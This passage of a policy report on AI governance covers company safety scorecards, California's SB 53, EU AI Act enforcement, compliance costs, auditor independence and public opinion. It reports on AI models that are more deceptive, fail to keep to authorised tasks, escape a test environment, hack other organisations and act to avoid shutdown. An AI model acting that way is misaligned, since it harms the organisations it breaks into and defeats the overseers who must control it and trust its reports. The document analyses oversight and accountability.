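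The method measures what companies disclose more than what they do, and this can make a score too low or too high. A company with excellent defences against theft may score too low because it has good reason not to describe them. Meta, on the other hand, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures.

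Even an accurate score would not show that a promise had changed a company's behavior. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 could sign, carry on as before and still earn the points.

### What the scorings found

On average, the companies met 53 percent of the White House items. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. This gap is consistent with the Forum's claim to spread good practice, but its members also build the most advanced models, and several of the commitments make little sense for companies that don't build such models.

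The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and the average was 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 23 percent, because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets no points for this commitment in their text but full marks in their table. Since one company's score can move an average by six points, small differences in these scores mean little. The researchers came from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, and they list only a Stanford fellowship as funding.

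Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies each year on disclosure alone. Its 2025 report, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items. They averaged 40 points, well below the previous year's average, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The drop may overstate the increase in secrecy, because the researchers had made several items harder and added four companies. Two of those four, xAI and the image company Midjourney, each scored 14.

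The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge conduct as well. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. The evidence included press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, and no company did better than C+.

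The experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much the experts agreed. One heading covers whether a company endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect a company's political position. The institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful.

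| Company | White House items met, on evidence to the end of 2024 | Safety Index grade, on evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28 points) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

The two scorings put different companies first, but OpenAI led Anthropic by only one item in the White House study. They differ more about Meta. The White House study gave Meta a point for protecting children, while one of the Index's reviewers called it "notorious for kids' safety issues", and a jury returned a $375 million finding against it. Both judgements can be correct, since Meta did take the steps it described. A buyer or regulator should care more about the jury's finding than about those steps.

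Mistral, the French developer, came last in the Index even though it has signed all of the EU's Code of Practice. The reviewers found no published safety framework. However, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and a company can meet much of it by giving confidential documents to the AI Office. Mistral could therefore have received its low grade without breaking the Code. Outsiders can learn little about compliance when the evidence goes only to a regulator.

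### OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

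OpenAI had also stopped work on a model the month before. According to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in its safety framework. So it moved the model into isolated testing and promised an outside evaluation. The framework made OpenAI stop and test the model but did not keep it off the market for long. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September with a "critical" rating.

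Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

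The argument has some force, and Google had made a similar one about safeguards that only some companies adopt. But the old pledge mattered most in this situation, because a company doesn't need a pledge to make it stop when stopping is easy. One of the Index's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened their pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

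So OpenAI kept a standard and Anthropic lowered one, but this doesn't make OpenAI the more reliable company. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI by weeks, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused alone. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny in September, after its models had broken into another company's systems in July. It had set the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

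Neither company broke its own rules in these cases. A scorer who compared each company's conduct only with its current framework would mark both as compliant and miss that Anthropic now promises less. Scorers also need to compare each new version of a framework with the previous one.

xAI's case is simpler. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could spot the problem because xAI had published both a number and the name of the test. Most company frameworks still describe their thresholds in words, which makes a similar lapse much harder to prove.

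### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, made such frameworks a legal duty when it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish one and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves most of the content to the company. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, as saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

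The Midas Project, a watchdog, made its first accusation in February, saying OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber risk as high, and under the framework that rating called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI answered that it needed them only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

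The second set of accusations, made in September, depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers that the EU's Code of Practice also lists, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, which the Midas Project counts as three violations.

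OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and says the new one explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. But according to the watchdog, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. This gap matters because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July.

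Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can accuse OpenAI but can't take it to court. If the state proved all three violations, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million, so the company would probably worry more about the publicity.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to hold back any model above a stated score can break the law by releasing one, whereas a promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law could therefore have forced Anthropic to explain its change of policy, but not to keep the old policy.

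### Using consumer law

California has also turned to older laws. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Six weeks before suing, Bonta had said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

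California alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs for several weeks that its agents had escaped, and by its own account it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

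If the state wins, a company's public assurances will carry legal weight even when no AI law requires the company to make them. The lawsuit could also produce better evidence than any scoring of companies, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over emails and test records. A scorer who relied on OpenAI's published account of its testing might have given the company full marks.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act similarly nationwide, because federal law lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people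 at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, Axios reported.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company did anything wrong. Deception law works best against companies that make specific claims. If a developer says nothing about how it runs its tests, the FTC has less to compare with the facts, though it could still argue that a practice is unfair.

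### The AI Office starts to enforce the AI Act

The EU's AI Office can demand answers without first showing that a company misled anyone. The Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Providers of the most powerful models were also asked about their duties on systemic risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models.

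After the summer's incidents, the AI Office asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

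Both companies replied, and in early December the Commission said it was still assessing their answers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of yearly sales. For a company with sales of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, equal to the maximum fines for 300 violations of SB 53.

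The EU's case could still fail, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models caused damage during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. If those experts are right, the AI Office has little power over models during testing, and a developer could follow the rules for every product it sells while running dangerous tests.

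### Do companies behave differently when a promise is enforceable?

Companies disclose more when the law requires it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, either new or updated, as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI's new framework covers loss of control, which its older one did not. The AI Office also got replies to questions that the companies had not answered in their voluntary disclosures.

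There is much less evidence that companies act more safely. The fuller frameworks often lack numerical thresholds and independent audits, and OpenAI has been accused of ignoring the new parts of its own. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but the AI Office did not yet have its powers.

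No one can tell whether the law led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave its own standards as the reason, but at the time SB 53 was in force, California's attorney general was watching, and the AI Office had probably sent the company a request. Fear of liability, concern for its reputation and worry about the model would all have been reasons to shelve it.

A fairer test would follow the same companies on the same items before and after a law took effect, and include some items that the law does not cover. Stanford's 2025 index could be the baseline for disclosure, since it appeared a month before SB 53 took effect. If companies' scores rose only on what the law requires them to publish, the law would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to keep those items unchanged, which they did not do between the last two editions. To learn whether conduct had changed too, they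 would need evidence from inside the companies, such as records of when each test took place and who could overrule the result.

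## What helps a company comply, and who should certify it

Some companies choose not to meet a standard, but a small firm may fail because it has nobody to do the work or can't tell what would count as meeting it. Suppose the firm that sells recruitment software has 15 employees and plans to launch a new product soon after the EU's high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027.

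### From classification to monitoring

1. Classify the system. The AI Act exempts some software in the areas it lists, for example if it only sorts CVs by language, but never software that profiles people. A program that ranks applicants on their education and experience does profile them, so it is high-risk.
2. Obtain the standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, counted about 35 that JTC 21 was preparing. At the usual price of €100 to €300 each, a full set would cost €3,500 to €10,500. The firm may pay less because of the 2024 court ruling on public access to harmonised standards, although ISO and IEC sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright.
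3. Build a quality management system. Firms told Kilian and colleagues that they typically need 12 months to comply with a single standard, even with outside help. EN 18286, the standard for this step, took effect about thirteen and a half months before the high-risk rules apply. The firm will have less time for the standards that are still unfinished.
4. Test the software. The firm has to measure its accuracy and look for bias, but a standard may not settle what result is good enough. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that EU standards usually avoid hard questions of value. To test for ethnic bias, the firm may use sensitive personal data only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not do, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.
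5. Write the technical documentation. A small firm can use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide.
6. Assess conformity. The firm checks its own quality system and documents against the Act, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database.
7. Monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply.

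### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per system. Its cost table listed another €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside review, which a recruitment firm that assesses itself would not pay. Employers that use the software would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance across the EU at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI.

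These figures leave out the cost of a quality management system. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, had put the total for a small business at up to €400,000, which is close to CEPS's upper figure plus a year of maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system.

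That assumption is fair for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a software firm with 15 employees. The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs about €170,000 to develop, so by CEPS's figures, a firm that starts from nothing could spend more on its quality system than on its product. It would recover some of that money if it later built other high-risk products, since they could use the same system.

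| What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Meeting the Act's requirements for one system, if the firm already has a quality system | €6,000–7,000, once |
| A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| What firms interviewed in 2025 expected to spend on compliance | About €100,000–300,000 a year |

The last row, from Kilian and colleagues, is a forecast by people who had not yet seen the finished standards and had some reason to make the burden sound heavy. The Commission's estimate was also weak. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of impact assessments, gave an early version a negative opinion. Nobody will know the actual costs until firms have gone through the process.

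### What 23 organisations found hard

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations, with 5 to about 4,000 staff, in fields from healthcare to defence. The organisations included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The sample was not random, and some of the organisations fall outside the high-risk rules. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems and benefits if firms need testing. Kilian also sits on the board of the German AI industry association, whose members benefit if the rules are light.

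The interviewees' most useful complaint was that they didn't know what evidence would satisfy an inspector. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its AI but was unsure which methods it could use to show that the AI worked. Others had the same problem with bias tests. The recruitment firm could spend months documenting how it built its software and still not know how large a sample to test.

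Small firms also lacked people. Several interviewees expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff and 10 to 20 percent of the founders' or managers' time. Healthcare companies were better prepared because they already followed rules on medical devices. Education companies had no such experience and struggled to interpret the requirements. Some established firms thought regulation would increase customers' trust.

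Interviewees wanted at least two years to adapt, guidance based on worked examples, clear information on costs, and a separate route for small firms. Some also asked for working groups that start-ups could realistically join. Kilian and colleagues also proposed fewer standards, early publication of nearly finished drafts, a free website where any company could read and comment on them, and regulators who answer questions directly.

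The 2026 amendments have since given firms part of this. They delayed the rules, and the European Parliament and Council extended a simplified way of setting up a quality system from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover can now use the short documentation form and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the app developers' trade group ACT, lists these among the changes the group had asked for.

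Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. She is largely right in the recruitment firm's case. A shorter form saves some writing, but the firm must still run the tests and report the results, and the amended Act requires the same level of protection whatever the firm's size. The firm does not yet have an example of an acceptable bias test, which would help it more than a shorter form.

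### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox can help a firm find out whether its own product complies. The firm and the national authority agree on a plan, which can include a trial with real employers. The firm then develops and tests its software under supervision for a limited time. At the end, the authority writes a report that the firm can use as evidence that it complies. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's advice in good faith, it cannot be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, though it still has to compensate any applicants it harms. Small firms normally take part for free.

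The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and economists later found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital in the two years after entering it than similar firms that had not yet entered. Investors apparently valued the supervision. The study did not measure whether the firms followed the rules better or treated customers more fairly.

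Spain started an AI sandbox before the Act required one. It selected 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and used the experience to write practical guides for other firms. The guides may prove more valuable than the sandbox itself, which can take only a small share of the firms that need help. Countries have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, and a firm whose country opens one on that date will have four months to use it before the hiring rules apply.

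### Testing facilities and the AI Standards Hub

The EU also helps to pay for facilities where companies can test AI for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and smart cities under realistic conditions. A company with a fruit-picking robot, for example, can test it in an orchard. None of the facilities specialises in hiring, so the recruitment firm would do better to go to one of the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which offer small companies advice, training and some testing, or to ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

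Britain's AI Standards Hub helps firms find out which standards exist. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, launched it in 2022 with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. The hub has a searchable database of standards, free training materials, and events where firms can learn how to join a committee. A British firm that sells in the EU could use it to follow JTC 21's work without hiring a consultant.

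It is too early to tell whether any of this makes firms more likely to comply with the AI Act, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Visitor numbers and completed courses show that firms want help. To find out whether the help works, an authority could assign places by lottery and later compare the documents and test results of firms that got a place with those of firms that applied but didn't.

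### University tools

Universities and research institutes provide tools that firms can use themselves. Aequitas, a free program from the University of Chicago, uses a system's decisions and details such as each person's sex to calculate how selection and error rates differ between groups. The recruitment firm could get results in an afternoon once it had the data. Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS publishes a catalogue that helps firms turn general aims such as reliability into criteria for a particular product.

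COMPL-AI links the text of the AI Act to test scores for large language models. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow released it in October 2024. They derived 12 technical requirements from six principles behind the Act, such as transparency and fairness, and linked those requirements to 27 benchmarks.

For example, Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, and the Act's recitals list non-discrimination among its principles. COMPL-AI turns this into a requirement that a model should not treat people differently because of characteristics such as sex. One benchmark gives the model a short description of a person, including age, education and sex, and has it predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The larger the gap between its predictions for men and women, the lower its score. COMPL-AI combines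 such results into a number from 0 to 1. In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 0.46 for discriminatory output, although most of the models tested averaged 0.75 or more across all the requirements.

A low score would give the recruitment firm good reason to choose another model or test more carefully. It would not show that the firm had broken the law, because the Act has no pass mark and the link between the article and the benchmark is the benchmark developers' interpretation. A high score would not clear the firm's product either. The income question uses American census data from 1994, and a model that handles it fairly could still mark down women when it reads Portuguese CVs against a particular employer's criteria. Model developers can also train on public benchmarks, which raises the score without making the model fairer. LatticeFlow sells AI assessments, so it gains if companies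 treat these scores as important, but anyone can check the tests because the code is public.

### Self-assessment and commercial auditors

Even with all this help, the recruitment firm may be the only one to judge the result. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and a small firm doesn't have to wait for one of the limited number of qualified inspectors. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications to be high-risk, which would be far too many for outsiders to examine closely before sale. But a firm that has spent its savings on a product has a strong reason to find it acceptable. National authorities can inspect the product later and fine the firm, but applicants may already have missed out on jobs by then.

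Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Researchers led by Cornell University checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. But the finding suggests that requiring an outside audit achieves little if nobody checks who needs one. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an audit that shows a large gap between men and women and keep using the tool.

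A commercial auditor can still help a lot. Someone who has tested twenty hiring tools will know where to look for bias, and can test for it without hoping for a particular result. The auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them, and the quality of the audit depends on what they are hired to examine.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means an outside body has examined how an organisation manages its AI. The auditors first review the organisation's documents, then find out whether people follow them by interviewing staff and looking at records. They check, for example, that someone is responsible for AI risks, that the organisation assesses how its systems could affect people, and that it corrects problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the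 competence of the certifiers.

An employer choosing between two suppliers of recruitment software could reasonably prefer the one with a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the supplier keeps records and would know whom to call if something went wrong. The employer should also check what the certificate covers, since a company can have only part of its business certified.

The certificate does not show that a model is safe. The auditors don't have to measure the gap between men and women, try to break through a chatbot's safeguards, or test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A firm could follow the standard, like any process standard, and still sell a biased product. The certificate also doesn't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

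Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. In 2026 it reported that its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The auditors may still have done their job well, because they had certified Anthropic's management, not the behaviour of models that did not yet exist.

### When the firm pays its assessor

An auditor who fails a client may lose the next contract, and clients can look for an auditor known to be lenient. This pressure can lead even an honest auditor to accept a small sample or give the client the benefit of the doubt. Other industries have tried several remedies.

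One way to keep auditors independent is to restrict what else they sell. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made them change the partner in charge of each audit every five years, and set up a board to inspect their work. Similarly, certifiers of management systems may not advise a client on a system they certify. These rules remove the temptation to protect a consulting contract, but the client still pays for the audit.

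Surprise visits are another remedy. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, so PIP could hide the material, and French inspectors uncovered the fraud only in 2010. EU law now requires certifiers of such devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A certifier of recruitment software could similarly submit test applications through an ordinary customer's account, so that the firm could not prepare a special version.

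The remedy with the best evidence is to stop the firm from choosing and paying its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the way auditors were paid.

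### Assessors paid from public money

The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for the US government's classified cyber tests of frontier models. Under its plan, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. The centres would examine the models, and government agencies would make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for federal use.

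This would deal with the main conflict of interest, but the centres would depend on the Defense Department instead. They might hesitate to criticise a test the department favoured or a model it wanted to use. The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but argues that this is manageable because the centres are already equipped for the work. The extra review makes sense for a handful of frontier models, which could do great damage, but checking recruitment software would be a poor use of a weapons laboratory.

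Universities could check such software through its ordinary interface, but they are not well suited to certifying thousands of products. Academics build careers on new findings, so they have little incentive to run the same bias test hundreds of times. They would be more useful designing the test and occasionally repeating a commercial auditor's work to check the results.

For hiring tools, a national authority could combine self-assessment with the Gujarat method. Every provider would assess its own product and pay into a fund, and the authority would pick some products at random and send an auditor of its choice. The Commission estimates that an outside check costs €3,000 to €7,500, so if the authority picked one product in twenty each year, providers would pay an average of €150 to €375 per product a year. The Commission's estimate covers only a review of the documents, so the fee would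 have to be higher if the auditor also tested the software. Even at several times that amount, the fee would be a small part of what a firm with 15 employees expects to spend on compliance.

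## Who should inform the public, and what informing achieves

People and organisations that inform the public about AI have different aims. A university could teach personnel managers to check a recruitment program's ranking before they reject anyone. A scientist could tell applicants that such programs sometimes mark women down. The firm that sells the program would like applicants to trust it, and a trade union might want them to demand a stricter law.

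| Aim | Who mainly pursues it | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Teach people to use AI safely | Universities, employers, AI companies | People catch the system's mistakes |
| Tell people about the risks | Scientists, government institutes, safety charities | People know what can go wrong and how likely it is |
| Win people's trust | AI companies, governments that want wider use | People rely on AI more |
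| Move people to political action | Campaign groups, and companies that want particular laws | Voters and legislators change what they do |

These aims can conflict. An applicant who hears about possible bias will probably trust the program less, which is a good result if the program is biased and a bad one if it isn't.

### What people think

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI is developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent said the pace is about right, and 8 percent said it is too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

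Most Americans still say AI is moving too fast when the pollster lets them answer "not sure." In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent of people surveyed in February answered "too quickly," 19 percent thought the pace was about right, and 16 percent said they were not sure.

Answers to questions about human extinction are more sensitive to wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, interviewers asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". They spoke to 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a Turkish news report. Of these, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Because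 the question included the word "potentially", someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand could honestly say they were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

Opinion hardly changed between the February and September polls, although in that time AI models broke into real organisations' systems and leaders of the companies that build them called for a slowdown. Pew's 63 percent in February is almost the same as the Associated Press's 64 percent in September. Quinnipiac reports that 53 percent now expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Perhaps the news only confirmed what people already believed.

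Over a longer period, politics seems to affect how concerned people are about AI. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the share was 61 percent among liberals and 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, though both groups had heard the same warnings. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may explain part of the gap, but YouGov's figures can't show that.

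Americans' attitudes to AI are not typical of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found almost equal excitement and nervousness about AI, often in the same people. Asians and Latin Americans were more excited, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Attitudes had changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

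A survey's sponsor can also affect how public opinion appears. In January, Ipsos (2026) reported from a 21-country survey for Google that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted their government to make protecting workers a high priority. Someone could give both answers, since only the first question forces a choice, but Google could still cite the first result and a trade union the second.

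### What people know

Americans don't feel much better informed about AI than they did in 2025. In March 2026, 14 percent said they knew a great deal about it and 19 percent said they knew hardly anything (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), compared with 12 and 17 percent in April 2025.

The largest study of training, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 39 percent had any formal or informal training in it. Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. People with training tended to trust AI more and to report more benefits from it.

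KPMG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to see low trust as a problem that training can fix. The survey can't show that training raises trust, because people who already like AI may be the ones who sign up for courses. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported the opposite pattern in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). The people who scored lowest on their tests of AI knowledge were the most eager to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them.

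*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 US adults for the campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, also tested knowledge. Respondents said which of 16 things AI could already do, and about a quarter got at least 12 right. Of that quarter, 79 percent thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers.

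Part of the link between knowledge and worry comes from how the pollsters scored answers, so the link does not establish that people worry more as they learn more. The pollsters counted it as correct to answer that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Those answers are well supported, but someone who fears AI is more likely to give them, whether or not they know the evidence. Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters also told people that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, an introduction that a developer's pollster would not have chosen.

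### Whom people trust

When Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, university researchers and international bodies ranked highest. Researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also ranked high. One in five people trusted nobody, and the share was 35 percent among those who had never used AI.

In September, only 24 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had a lot of trust or some trust in company leaders, and 45 percent had none at all. Many people are also suspicious of rules that companies write. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 43 percent thought regulations drafted by industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

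Yet when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first, with 28 percent. State governments got 26 percent, Congress 24 and the president 11. The industry led only because the 61 percent who chose government were split among those three. In the Associated Press poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Governments elsewhere start with more public trust, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asians as the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI.

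These results favour universities as the public's source on risk, with two reservations. Most people don't know who pays for academic research on AI, and some might trust it less if they did. People also get little of their information from universities. Bryson Gillette's respondents mostly learned about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, so they usually hear about academic findings indirectly.

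### Courses and training

The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology firm, together launched the best-known public course, *Elements of AI*, in 2018. It is free, takes 30 hours or more, and requires no programming. Students learn, for example, how a spam filter uses probability to sort email, and the last part covers social questions such as bias and privacy.

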